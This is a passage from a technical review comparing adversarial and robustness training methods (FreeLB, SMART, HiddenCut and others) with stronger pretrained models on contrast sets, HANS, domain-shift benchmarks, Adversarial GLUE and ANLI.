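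The differences are also small in absolute terms. HiddenCut, a paper that tested another method on the IMDB contrast set, reports 588 examples in the set. If both teams used the same version, BERT's drop of 2.1 points corresponds to about 12 reviews and RoBERTa's drop of 0.4 points to two or three.

The origin of the SNLI items is also unclear. Wang, Ding and colleagues credit them to Gardner and colleagues, whose collection has no SNLI set. The items may instead come from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, who had crowdworkers revise SNLI pairs so that the label changed.

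The paper does not report consistency scores for FreeLB. Consistency would be the more direct measure because it requires the model to get both the original and the edited item right. Standard BERT's consistency was 82.4% on IMDB and 65.1% on SNLI. Based on these results, FreeLB is unlikely to bring a large gain on contrast sets, but the evidence that it does harm is weak.

Training for steady predictions doesn't always lower contrast-set scores. In *HiddenCut*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-base while blanking out the internal vectors for a run of neighbouring words after each layer. They usually blanked out the words the model attended to most, so that it had to use other clues. They also penalised differences between the model's predictions for the intact and blanked-out versions. The method needs no search for a worst-case direction.

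They fine-tuned the model on SST-2 and tested it on edited IMDB reviews. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.8% on the contrast set and from 88.4% to 90.4% on 733 reviews that crowdworkers edited to reverse the sentiment. When they fine-tuned on MNLI, accuracy on HANS rose from 67.8% to 71.2%. The gain on the contrast set amounts to only about 19 more reviews classified correctly, but there is no sign that the consistency penalty made the model ignore edits that changed the sentiment.

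The HiddenCut experiments also included ALUM, which scored 88.1% on MNLI against HiddenCut's 88.2%. But Chen, Shen and colleagues report ALUM's results only on GLUE. Testing the same ALUM models on HANS and the edited reviews would have provided some of the missing evidence.

### Training on examples where the answer changes

Researchers can also counter a known shortcut by adding training examples on which it fails. Rajič and colleagues added 1,000 HANS training items to MNLI, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.2% to 94.2%, a gain four times that from TAT. Adding only 100 items raised it to 60.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points across runs. The training and test items come from the same templates, so the model may have learned those sentence patterns without getting better at general inference.

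Chen, Ji and Evans generated their examples automatically. Their method pulls the model's internal representation of a sentence towards that of a version with synonyms and pushes it away from that of a version with an antonym. For RoBERTa on MNLI, one version of the method cut the success rate of antonym attacks from 56% to 33% and synonym attacks from 31% to 28%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The model became more sensitive to antonyms without becoming less resistant to synonyms, but the attacks used the same kinds of word swap as the training.

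In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write the contrast sets. Lin took 500 SNLI test items for each label, and the model rewrote each hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels. This took 90 minutes and produced 3,000 items, a tenth of which Lin checked by hand. Lin then added the new items to SNLI's 550,000 training pairs and fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model.

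| Test | SNLI only | SNLI plus 3,000 contrast items |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI test set | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Contrast set used in training | 83.2 | 90.6 |
| New contrast set | 85.0 | 87.9 |

The 7.4-point gain on the first contrast set shows little because the model trained on those items. The 2.9-point gain on the new set is more meaningful. The additional training corrected 4.7% of the new items and introduced errors on 1.7%, so the gain has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The gain is much too large to be due to the chance selection of test items, though a different random seed might change it.

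But Gemini wrote both contrast sets, so the model may have learned patterns in Gemini's writing. Lin quotes two items that the model got right only after the additional training. Both are contradictions with "fewer than" in the hypothesis, so a model could get them right by associating that phrase with contradiction. Training a model on the hypotheses alone would show how much such cues contribute, and testing on a contrast set written by people would show whether the gain carries over to human-written examples.

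## Accuracy on new domains

Embedding-space adversarial training could raise scores on domain-shift tests simply by improving in-distribution accuracy, because a model that gets better on data like its training data usually gets better on other data too. A higher score on a new domain therefore shows extra robustness only if it exceeds what the in-distribution improvement predicts. This excess is called effective robustness.

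Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, took the measure over from research on image classifiers. They plot each model as a point, with its in-distribution score x across the page and its score y on new data up the page. They then fit a line a + bx through ordinary fine-tuned models and see how far above it another model lies:

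effective robustness = y − (a + bx)

Suppose three ordinary models score 80, 85 and 90 in distribution and 50, 56 and 62 on a new dataset. Their scores lie on the line y = 1.2x − 46. Adversarial training then produces a model that scores 92 in distribution, for which the line predicts 64.4 on the new dataset. A score of 64.4 there would be an improvement but would show no effective robustness, while a score of 67.4 would show 3 points of effective robustness.

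A simpler measure, the gap between the two scores, can be misleading. In this example the gap narrows from 30 points for the weakest ordinary model to 28 for the best, even though nothing was done to improve robustness. If the line's slope were below 1, the gap would widen as models improved. The gap and the line agree only when the slope is exactly 1, because the gap is then the same everywhere on the line.

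### BERT on neighbouring datasets

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) report the most favourable results in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on one source of text and tested it on a related one, using pairs of sources from an earlier study of pretrained models by Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues. Two of the sources were SST-2 and IMDb, which both contain film reviews. The others were genres of MNLI and parts of STS-B, a dataset for rating how similar two sentences are.

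Yi and colleagues used the min-max objective with the correct labels. They limited the length of the perturbation in one version and the size of each coordinate in the other. The table gives accuracy on the new data, or for STS-B, 100 times the correlation with human ratings. The figure in brackets is the difference from the same model's in-distribution score.

| Trained on | Tested on | Standard | Limited length | Limited coordinates |
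|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDb | 90.1 (−3.5) | 91.5 (−2.1) | 91.3 (−2.6) |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 87.0 (−7.4) | 88.5 (−6.4) | 88.1 (−6.6) |
| MNLI, telephone | MNLI, letters | 82.5 (−0.6) | 83.8 (+0.6) | 84.1 (+1.2) |
| MNLI, telephone | MNLI, face-to-face | 81.6 (−1.5) | 83.6 (+0.4) | 83.6 (+0.7) |
| STS-B, image captions | STS-B, video captions | 89.5 (−8.9) | 90.6 (−7.2) | 90.1 (−6.3) |
| STS-B, video captions | STS-B, image captions | 84.1 (−14.4) | 83.6 (−13.8) | 83.1 (−13.5) |
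| STS-B, headlines | STS-B, news sentences | 62.1 (−35.5) | 64.5 (−32.3) | 67.7 (−28.1) |
| STS-B, news sentences | STS-B, headlines | 75.6 (−22.0) | 75.3 (−22.1) | 76.1 (−21.4) |

On film reviews and MNLI, every score on new data rose by 1.1 to 2.0 points, while in-distribution accuracy changed by at most half a point. Unless out-of-distribution accuracy rises very steeply with in-distribution accuracy on these datasets, most of the gain is effective robustness. This is consistent with smoothness helping on unfamiliar text.

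The STS-B results are harder to interpret. When the model moved from video captions to image captions, limiting the coordinates lowered its score on the new data by 1.0 point. The gap still narrowed because the in-distribution score fell by more, 1.9 points. The in-distribution scores also look too high. Standard training reached 97.6 to 98.6, whereas Jiang and colleagues got a correlation of 89.2 from BERT-base on the STS-B development set. Perhaps the model had already trained on some of the in-distribution test pairs. If so, part of the narrower gap would only mean that adversarial training made it memorise less.

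Yi and colleagues report one score per model and no measure of spread. They also have no run with random noise. This matters because in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, noise alone raised BERT-base's IMDb accuracy by 0.6 to 1.0 points, while two of three VAT models lost accuracy.

### What the theory guarantees

Yi and colleagues expected these gains because of a theorem. Suppose that, on average, a model's loss changes by at most ε anywhere within a distance 2r of its training examples. Suppose also that every example in the new data can be paired with one from the old distribution no more than r away. With probability at least 1 − θ, the gap between the model's error on the new data and its training error is then at most

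ε + M · √[ ( (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · ln 2 + 2 ln(1/θ) ) / n ]

where M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of coordinates in an input, D is the largest distance between two inputs (adding up the differences in all coordinates), and n is the number of training examples.

The first term matches the intuition that a smooth model performs well on nearby data. The second makes the guarantee uninformative for text. With a 30-word-piece input to BERT-base, which has 23,040 coordinates, and MNLI's 393,000 training examples, the second term falls below M, the maximum possible loss, only if r is more than about 2.9 times the square root of D. D is at least about 1, because even two neighbouring words are that far apart, so r would have to be at least about 2.9 in every coordinate. Changes that large can turn almost any word into any other, so a model whose loss hardly changed under them would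 be making predictions that hardly depend on the input.

Yi and colleagues also note that the bound does not cover data far from the training distribution. In their experiments with images, the effect of adversarial training depended on the kind of shift. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested it on corrupted copies. Adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation of each pixel raised accuracy from 35% to 80% on images with random noise, which resembles the perturbations used in training, but lowered it from 67% to 41% on images with artificial fog. A change of genre or subject in text has little in common with a small shift of every word vector, so gains as large as those on noisy images would be surprising.

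### SMART's two claims

Jiang and colleagues offer two results as evidence that SMART helps with changes of domain. One comes from fine-tuning on small shares of the SNLI and SciTail training data, which they call domain adaptation. But in each case the fine-tuning and test data came from the same dataset, and only the number of labelled examples varied.

Most of the improvement in that test came from multi-task training rather than SMART. With 549 SNLI examples, plain BERT scored 52.5%. MT-DNN, the BERT model that had already trained on several language tasks, scored 82.1%, and adding SMART raised this to 82.7%. Multi-task training therefore accounted for 29.6 of the 30.2 points gained, which is unsurprising because one of its tasks was MNLI. With 23 SciTail examples, the three models scored 51.2%, 81.9% and 82.3%.

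Even the last few tenths of a point may reflect differences in earlier training data as well as SMART's penalty. Jiang and colleagues ran their own multi-task training on five tasks to save computation, while the published MT-DNN had trained on nearly all of GLUE.

The second claim does involve new genres. On MNLI, SMART raised BERT-base from 84.5% to 85.6% on the matched development set, which has familiar genres, and from 84.4% to 86.0% on the mismatched one, which has new genres. Jiang and colleagues conclude that SMART "alleviates the domain shifting issue", because the model now does better on the new genres than on the familiar ones. The gain was 1.6 points on new genres and 1.1 on familiar ones. The half-point difference is about 50 items out of nearly 10,000, which is roughly one standard error for a difference between two such gains.

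They also cite RoBERTa-large, which scored 91.1% on matched and 91.3% on mismatched genres with SMART. But they give no mismatched score for standard RoBERTa, so their table doesn't show whether it already did as well on the new genres as on the familiar ones. On the official test sets, SMART scored slightly higher on matched genres (91.0%) than on mismatched ones (90.8%). The two sets can also differ slightly in difficulty for reasons unrelated to domain. At best, SMART helps about as much on MNLI's unfamiliar genres as on its familiar ones.

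Pereira and colleagues' gains on MedNLI were much larger, but may reflect one poor run of the standard model.

### Fifteen question-answering datasets

Awadalla and colleagues ran the broadest test, evaluating more than 350 question-answering models on 16 datasets. SQuAD was the in-distribution dataset. The other 15 included questions about Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, *New York Times* articles, film plots, school textbooks, English exams and biomedical papers. None of these 15 datasets came from altering existing questions to fool a model.

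Two of the training methods, FreeLB and R3F, were meant to improve robustness. FreeLB used two passes per update and a perturbation limit of 0.6. The paper also describes R3F as adversarial training, although its perturbations are random. The methods did not include SMART, ALUM or TAT.

Awadalla and colleagues found that neither method noticeably improved effective robustness. The models lay close to the same line as ordinary fine-tuned ones. The paper shows this in a scatter plot and gives no score for either method, so readers can't tell whether FreeLB was on the line or half a point above or below it.

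The result is strong evidence against a large effect. The 15 datasets differ widely, and averaging over them reduces the influence of any one. Six runs of RoBERTa-large with different random seeds had almost the same average effective robustness, which makes it less likely that an unlucky run hid a big gain. But a one-point advantage, about what Yi and colleagues found, would be hard to see in a plot of models from 11 million to 175 billion parameters.

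A model on the line can still have improved. If FreeLB raised a model's SQuAD score by a point, the line would predict a higher average on the other datasets too, and someone who needs a model for biomedical questions would welcome that. But FreeLB seems to improve accuracy on those datasets only in the same way as anything else that raises the SQuAD score.

### FreeLB on the BOSS benchmark

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier tests of this kind were too easy. They used a model that turns sentences into vectors to score the pairwise similarity of seven sentiment datasets, with 100 meaning identical. SST and IMDb scored 84.6, among the highest, while SST and a set of tweets scored 40.5. A model that does well on both SST and IMDb may therefore not have faced much of a shift.

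Yuan and colleagues tested five methods, including FreeLB, on their benchmark, BOSS. For each of five tasks, BOSS has one large training dataset and three test datasets chosen to differ from it and to lower a standard model's score. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BOSS as a notable effort to make out-of-distribution evaluation harder.

The table shows FreeLB's results on the 15 test datasets. The scores are F1 for finding names and answering questions, and accuracy for the other tasks. The number after each training dataset's name is FreeLB's gain or loss on held-out data from that dataset.

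| Task and training data | Test data | Human adversaries | Standard | FreeLB | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: Amazon reviews (+0.45) | DynaSent | partly | 47.38 | 47.94 | +0.56 |
| | SemEval (tweets) | no | 49.90 | 47.88 | −2.02 |
| | SST (film reviews) | no | 75.16 | 76.66 | +1.50 |
| Toxic comments: Civil Comments (−1.52) | AdvCivil | no, a program | 57.47 | 63.55 | +6.08 |
| | Implicit Hate (tweets) | no | 63.77 | 62.22 | −1.55 |
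| | ToxiGen (written by GPT-3) | no | 68.83 | 67.98 | −0.85 |
| NLI: MNLI (+0.43) | ANLI | yes | 36.19 | 36.13 | −0.06 |
| | ContractNLI (contracts) | no | 37.06 | 40.94 | +3.88 |
| | WANLI (written by GPT-3) | no | 63.32 | 63.58 | +0.26 |
| Finding names: Few-NERD (+0.19) | CoNLL (news) | no | 69.10 | 66.66 | −2.44 |
| | E-NER (legal text) | no | 48.01 | 50.84 | +2.83 |
| | WNUT (social media) | no | 45.45 | 47.77 | +2.32 |
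| Answering questions: SQuAD (+0.37) | AdversarialQA | yes | 51.19 | 51.07 | −0.12 |
| | NewsQA | no | 63.77 | 65.03 | +1.26 |
| | SearchQA (quiz questions) | no | 37.47 | 39.57 | +2.10 |

FreeLB did better than standard training on nine of the 15 test datasets and worse on six. It gained 0.9 points on average (standard error 0.6 across datasets), and its average change on the five training datasets was zero. Yuan and colleagues judge it the most effective of the five methods but conclude that none of them improves much on standard fine-tuning. Label smoothing, a common regulariser that trains a model to be slightly less than certain of each label, lost 0.2 points on average, which is weak evidence against the idea that any regulariser would do as well as FreeLB.

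Much of FreeLB's average gain comes from two datasets, and the gain on neither is convincing. One is AdvCivil, which consists of comments that a program altered to fool a classifier. Yuan and colleagues found that models that do better on ordinary comments tend to do worse on AdvCivil, so FreeLB's loss of 1.5 points on ordinary comments would itself predict some gain on AdvCivil. Their standard model also has two scores on AdvCivil, 57.47 in the comparison of methods and 50.67 in a later table that is supposed to repeat it, and the difference between them is larger than FreeLB's gain.

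On ContractNLI, two language models with no training on the task both scored 46.29, presumably because they gave the same answer to every item and it was right that percentage of the time. The standard model and FreeLB both score lower, so FreeLB's gain of 3.9 points may reflect a change in how often the model gives each answer. Without ContractNLI and AdvCivil, FreeLB's average gain is 0.3 points.

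The question-answering gains could also follow the trend. Yuan and colleagues found that scores on new datasets rise slowly at first as the SQuAD score improves, then steeply, so a small SQuAD gain can accompany a larger gain on new datasets when the SQuAD score is already high. For NLI, they found that ANLI accuracy first falls and then rises as MNLI accuracy improves, so no single straight line can predict ANLI accuracy from MNLI accuracy.

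FreeLB barely changed scores on datasets that contain human-written attacks. It lost 0.06 points on ANLI and 0.12 on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a reading-comprehension model. It gained 0.56 on DynaSent, which mixes sentences written to fool a model with naturally difficult ones. The FreeLB models had no human-written attacks in their training data, and neither did the models that Wang and colleagues trained on SNLI and MNLI alone, for which the effect was also close to zero.

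The model size used in this comparison is uncertain. The paper says it applied the methods to T5-base for every task except finding names, but the standard sentiment scores are identical to those of T5-large elsewhere in the paper. "Base" may be a slip, but if FreeLB did run on the smaller model, the table understates what it can do.

### Repeated runs on sentiment and NLI

Unlike the other studies, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *ROAST*, tested several methods with three random seeds each and included enough ordinary models to fit a line. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 or MNLI and tested it on other datasets for the same task. The five sentiment datasets were Yelp, Amazon and IMDb reviews, edited IMDb reviews, and lines of poetry. The seven NLI datasets included HANS and WANLI, so the NLI average doesn't measure domain shift alone.

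They also fine-tuned five other large pretrained models in the standard way. In linear fits to the six standard models, each extra point of accuracy on SST-2 corresponds to 0.99 extra points on the new sentiment data, and each extra point on MNLI corresponds to 1.22 extra points on the new NLI data. In the table, "against the trend" is the change in accuracy on new data minus the change expected from these slopes.

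| Fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large | SST-2 | New sentiment data | Against the trend | MNLI | New NLI data | Against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3 | 91.8 | – | 90.0 | 64.3 | – |
| One-step perturbation | 96.5 | 91.8 | −0.2 | 90.2 | 64.2 | −0.4 |
| FreeLB | 96.3 | 91.9 | +0.1 | 90.3 | 64.9 | +0.3 |
| SMART | 96.9 | 91.5 | −0.9 | 90.7 | 63.3 | −2.0 |
| R3F (random noise) | 96.6 | 91.8 | −0.3 | 90.4 | 63.5 | −1.3 |

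FreeLB is almost exactly on the trend for both tasks. SMART has the best in-distribution scores in the table and the worst scores on new data. The trend slopes are rough because each is based on six models, but SMART's result hardly depends on them, since its accuracy on new data fell outright. On NLI it fell by 1.0 point, about three standard errors given the spread between seeds.

Kim and colleagues tried the one-step perturbation on all six pretrained models. On average, it raised accuracy by 0.4 points on SST-2 and 0.5 on the new sentiment data, as the trend predicts. Nearly all of the gain on the new sentiment data came from one model, ALBERT. On NLI, the perturbation raised accuracy by 0.2 points on MNLI and gave no gain on the new data.

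Larger perturbations did not help either. FreeLB++, a version with ten steps and no limit on perturbation size, scored 91.8% on the new sentiment data, the same as standard training. On a group of adversarial sentiment tests, it scored 72.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary FreeLB and 66.3% for standard training. Those tests include synonym swaps that TextFooler chose to fool a standard RoBERTa, which puts the standard model at a disadvantage. Even so, accuracy rose on the adversarial tests but not on the new data, so a gain on adversarial text is a poor guide to performance in a new domain.

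On the edited IMDb reviews, all four methods in the table did slightly worse than standard training. FreeLB lost 0.5 points and SMART lost 1.3. FreeLB also did worse than standard training on contrast sets.

### Why the studies disagree

The positive and negative findings conflict less than they seem to. Yi and colleagues report gains of a point or two on new data when the training and test datasets were closely related. Awadalla and colleagues report that FreeLB did not stand out from the trend across 15 datasets that were more varied. A small benefit that shrinks as the datasets become less similar would explain both results, as would a benefit that mostly tracks in-distribution accuracy.

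Distance between domains can't be the whole explanation, because the benefit also varies between studies that use the same pair of datasets. Yi and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy by 1.3 to 1.4 points when BERT-base was trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. With RoBERTa-large, Kim and colleagues gained 0.4 points with FreeLB and lost 0.3 with SMART. The difference could arise because RoBERTa-large is a stronger pretrained model, which may leave less for adversarial training to correct.

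It could equally come from ordinary details of the experiments. Kim and colleagues' standard RoBERTa-large scored 88.8% on IMDb, below the 90.1% that Yi and colleagues got from standard BERT-base, although RoBERTa scores higher on SST-2. So something in the set-up, perhaps how much of each long review the model processed, mattered about as much as adversarial training did. With effects this small, one score from one laboratory can't settle whether the training helps. In the studies with repeated runs or many datasets, the average benefit beyond the trend was close to zero.

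## Comparison with larger pretrained models

A third view is that these methods may help a little, but the choice of pretrained model matters far more. RoBERTa appeared within a year of BERT, and ALBERT, ELECTRA, T5 and DeBERTa soon followed. If newer models resist attacks better than a BERT or RoBERTa trained with SMART or FreeLB, then switching to a newer model is a better way to gain robustness than changing how the old one is fine-tuned.

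### Adversarial GLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, tested both options on the same 4,978 items. They altered examples from five GLUE tasks with programs that swap words, insert typos or rearrange sentences. These attacks targeted a BERT, a RoBERTa and a RoBERTa ensemble, and an altered item had to fool all three. Five people then labelled each remaining item, and the team kept it only if at least four chose the original label. The filters removed about 90% of the successful attacks. The team also added items with distracting text and items from existing human-crafted tests, including ANLI. They trained every model on ordinary GLUE data.

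In the table, the MNLI score is the average over the matched and mismatched sets. The score for QQP, the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, is the average of accuracy and F1.

| Model | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP | Average | Ordinary GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 33.0 | 27.9 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 27.2 | 33.7 | 85.8 |
| ELECTRA-large | 58.6 | 17.4 | 23.0 | 57.5 | 51.9 | 41.7 | 93.2 |
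| RoBERTa-large | 58.5 | 45.2 | 45.4 | 52.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 91.4 |
| T5-large | 60.6 | 43.7 | 62.8 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 56.8 | 90.4 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 66.8 | 48.0 | 73.0 | 63.8 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 91.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | 57.9 | 55.4 | 79.0 | 57.9 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 92.7 |
| BERT with SMART | 25.2 | 25.1 | 38.2 | 34.6 | 28.4 | 30.3 | 85.7 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 50.9 | 40.8 | 70.4 | 52.2 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 92.6 |
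| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 61.7 | 29.6 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 36.6 | 50.5 | 92.3 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 47.6 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 54.9 | 42.4 | 46.0 | 89.1 |

SMART raised RoBERTa's average by 3.5 points and FreeLB raised it by 0.3, while InfoBERT lowered it by 4.2. RoBERTa scored 16.5 points higher than BERT, and DeBERTa scored 10.7 points higher than RoBERTa.

Even SMART's 3.5-point average gain depends on one task, RTE, where its score rose by 25 points. RTE counts for a fifth of the average although it has only 304 items. On the other four tasks, RoBERTa with SMART averages 1.9 points less than standard RoBERTa. FreeLB's net gain is small, but its changes on individual tasks range from +17 points on RTE to −16 on MNLI.

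BERT's average score was 3.4 points lower with SMART, and its scores fell on four of the five tasks. Part of that drop may come from a difference in model size, because the paper doesn't specify which size of BERT was trained with SMART. That model's accuracy on ordinary MNLI was about a point lower than standard BERT-large's, which would be consistent with BERT-base.

Wang, Xu and colleagues searched over settings for the three robust training methods but used fixed settings for standard BERT and RoBERTa, which should have favoured the robust methods. However, they report only one score per model, and InfoBERT's training seems to have gone badly, since it scored 74% on ordinary RTE, against 87% for standard RoBERTa.

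The filter favours the newer models, because every automatic word swap had to fool a BERT and a RoBERTa but none had to fool T5, ALBERT or DeBERTa. The 10.7-point gap between RoBERTa and DeBERTa therefore probably overstates DeBERTa's advantage. The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is fairer, since the attacks targeted both.

Wang, Xu and colleagues reply that ELECTRA wasn't a target either and still scored lower than RoBERTa. But ELECTRA matched or beat RoBERTa on three tasks, and its average is low because of MNLI and RTE. RTE has only two labels, so reversing all of ELECTRA's answers would raise its score from 23% to 77%, close to DeBERTa's 79%. The attacks may have exposed a real weakness in ELECTRA, or the evaluation may have mixed up the labels. Either way, ELECTRA's low average is weak evidence that the filter was fair.

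### The human-crafted items

The human-crafted items come from four sources. CheckList uses templates to test negation and the order of events, as in "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." StressTest uses rules to generate problems about numbers. The other two sources are ANLI and Adversarial SQuAD, and only the ANLI items came from people trying to fool a model.

| Model | CheckList (303 items) | StressTest (194) | ANLI (193) | Adversarial SQuAD (57) |
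|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 16.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| ELECTRA-large | 32.2 | 26.3 | 26.9 | 52.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 37.8 | 28.4 | 16.6 | 35.1 |
| T5-large | 69.0 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 52.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 45.6 | 39.7 | 26.9 | 43.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | 45.1 | 52.1 | 22.8 | 54.4 |
| BERT with SMART | 8.2 | 18.6 | 10.4 | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 39.3 | 28.4 | 15.5 | 31.6 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 66.9 | 23.7 | 29.0 | 64.9 |
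| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 34.3 | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.9 |

RoBERTa with SMART got two fewer ANLI items right than standard RoBERTa, but SMART raised RoBERTa's average on the word-level attacks from 56% to 62%. The difference between these results may again come from RTE, rather than from whether a program or a person wrote the test items. RTE counts for a fifth of each word-level score, so a 25-point gain there would add about 5 points by itself, and none of the human-crafted items belong to RTE.

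FreeLB has the highest ANLI score of all ten models, 12 points above standard RoBERTa. This is the best result for adversarial training in the benchmark, and it goes against the third view. But it is hard to believe, because earlier experiments that trained without ANLI data found that FreeLB changed ANLI accuracy by about a point or less. All ten models score below the 33% expected from guessing on ANLI, and the FreeLB model is also below 33% on MNLI as a whole, where standard RoBERTa scores 45%. A model that became less accurate on every kind of MNLI item could move closer to chance on both datasets, which would raise its ANLI score and lower its MNLI score.

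FreeLB's high score on Adversarial SQuAD has a similar weakness. The correct response to all 57 items is that the sentence doesn't contain the answer, so a model that tends to give that response will do well.

### Gains on one scale

The next table sets gains from adversarial training beside gains from a different pretrained model.

| Test | Change in training | Gain | Change of pretrained model | Gain |
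|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | CreAT on BERT-base | 2.3 | BERT-base to DeBERTa-large | 20.7 |
| Adversarial GLUE | SMART on RoBERTa-large | 3.5 | RoBERTa-large to DeBERTa-large | 10.7 |
| HANS | TAT on BERT-base | 10.4 | DistilRoBERTa to RoBERTa-large | 16.7 |
| HANS | VAT on BERT-base | 9.3 | BERT-base to BERT-large | 9.5 |
| AddSent | VAT on BERT-base | 6.6 | BERT-base to BERT-large | 5.3 |

In every row except TAT's, both gains come from the same study. The RoBERTa figures in the TAT row come from *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (Stacey and Rei, 2023). After training on MNLI, RoBERTa-large scored 76.6% on HANS and DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa, scored 59.9%. TAT brought BERT-base to 65.8%. Standard RoBERTa-base, which is about the same size as BERT-base, scored 67.8% in the HiddenCut experiments, so better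 pretraining achieved at least as much as TAT without a larger model or adversarial training. HANS scores vary so much between runs and training recipes that a two-point difference means little, but the 11-point gap between TAT and RoBERTa-large is harder to attribute to that variation.

The last two rows, from Cheng and colleagues, support the claim that an adversarially trained BERT-base can match BERT-large on hard tests, though not in ordinary accuracy. Moving from BERT-base to BERT-large removed 23% of the errors on HANS and 12% of those on MNLI, and TAT removed almost the same shares. Adversarial training is therefore not the only change that removes a larger share of errors on HANS than on MNLI.

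On ANLI, RoBERTa's advantage over BERT is hard to measure because the writers of each round attacked a particular model, which lowers that model's score on that round. When Nie and colleagues trained both large models on the full data mixture, RoBERTa scored 4.4 points higher by the printed totals and 5.7 points higher by the recalculated total. RoBERTa's lead was 16.4 points on round 1 but less than a point on rounds 2 and 3. ALUM's corrected gain for RoBERTa is about 2 points.

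XLNet allows a fairer comparison because the annotators never attacked it. On rounds 2 and 3, where BERT wasn't a target either, XLNet scored 2.4 and 4.8 points higher than BERT-large. With BERT-base, ALUM beat its equal-time control by 2.2 and 1.3 points on the same rounds. Weighted by the number of items, the average gains were 3.7 points for XLNet and 1.7 for ALUM. Moving from BERT-large to XLNet therefore helped perhaps twice as much as the adversarial penalty, and DeBERTa's much higher score shows that improvements in pretraining quickly added up to larger gains.

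### Size, data and architecture

RoBERTa's advantage over BERT comes mostly from its pretraining, so "larger" describes the difference between these models poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues credit the greater diversity of RoBERTa's pretraining text. When they tested models on new domains in 2020, larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, but RoBERTa lost less than BERT-large. The amount of text can't fully explain how well models handle new domains. BERT was trained on about 3 billion word pieces and GloVe, an older set of word vectors, on about 840 billion, yet models built on GloVe generalized much worse to new domains.

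DeBERTa, ALBERT and T5 differ from RoBERTa in both architecture and pretraining, so Adversarial GLUE can't show which change made them more robust. The HANS comparison has the same problem, because DistilRoBERTa is both smaller than RoBERTa-large and compressed. Hendrycks and colleagues found that compression can itself reduce robustness.

Newer models allow cleaner tests of the effect of model size. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) compared the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, which share the same training data. The larger one scored about 10 points higher on ANLI and at most 2.5 points higher on MNLI. Madaan and colleagues trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from scratch on the same text. The larger model began to improve on ANLI after training on 250 billion word pieces and passed a fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion, while the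 smaller one progressed much more slowly. At this scale, size clearly helps, but only with enough training. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had scored little better than chance on ANLI in 2020.

### Cost, and adding one to the other

Adversarial training roughly doubles the compute needed for fine-tuning, which is small to begin with, whereas pretraining needs far more. Madaan and colleagues used 512 GPUs for each of their runs. Even ALUM's short continuation of RoBERTa's pretraining took about 5,400 GPU-hours.

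That comparison matters to someone who has to pay for pretraining, but most users don't. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are free to download, and fine-tuning either costs about as much as fine-tuning another model of the same size. The stronger argument for adversarial training is that it doesn't make the model more expensive to run afterwards. BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, so each prediction costs more. If an adversarially trained BERT-base is good enough, an organisation that processes millions of documents could save a lot of money by using it instead.

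Users can also apply the same training to a better pretrained model, though the gain in points usually shrinks as the model improves. CreAT's gain on ANLI was about half as large for DeBERTa-large as for BERT-base, and ALUM's gain on AddSent was about half as large for RoBERTa-large as for BERT-base.

But better models also have fewer errors left to remove, and the share of errors that adversarial training removes does not clearly decline as models improve. On ANLI, CreAT removed 4.4% of BERT-base's errors and 3.8% of DeBERTa's, a difference well within the noise. On AddSent, ALUM removed 12% of RoBERTa's errors and 14% of BERT-base's, or 10% of BERT-base's when compared with the equal-time control.

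Stacey and Rei's results show a similar pattern with a different training approach. They trained models on SNLI and tested them on MNLI. Their best method used generated examples and the averaged predictions of several models, with no perturbations. It raised BERT's accuracy from about 75.0% to 76.4% and DeBERTa's from about 84.7% to 86.0%. The gain was almost the same for both models, but switching from BERT to DeBERTa raised accuracy about seven times as much.

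SMART shows the opposite pattern on Adversarial GLUE, where it lowers BERT's score and raises RoBERTa's. No simple rule fits all of these results, and none of the comparisons includes a model larger than DeBERTa-large.

### ANLI scores since 2024

Large language models now score well above the models of 2019 on ANLI. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on the round 3 development set. The models did poorly with no examples in the prompt and much better with one, and the improvement levelled off at about ten examples. None exceeded 70% accuracy, but the larger ones far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT.

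Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight models in November 2026, with no examples in the prompt. They also reran the RoBERTa-large model that Nie and colleagues released. The ANLI column gives the unweighted average of the three rounds.

| Model | ANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 77.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 81.5 |
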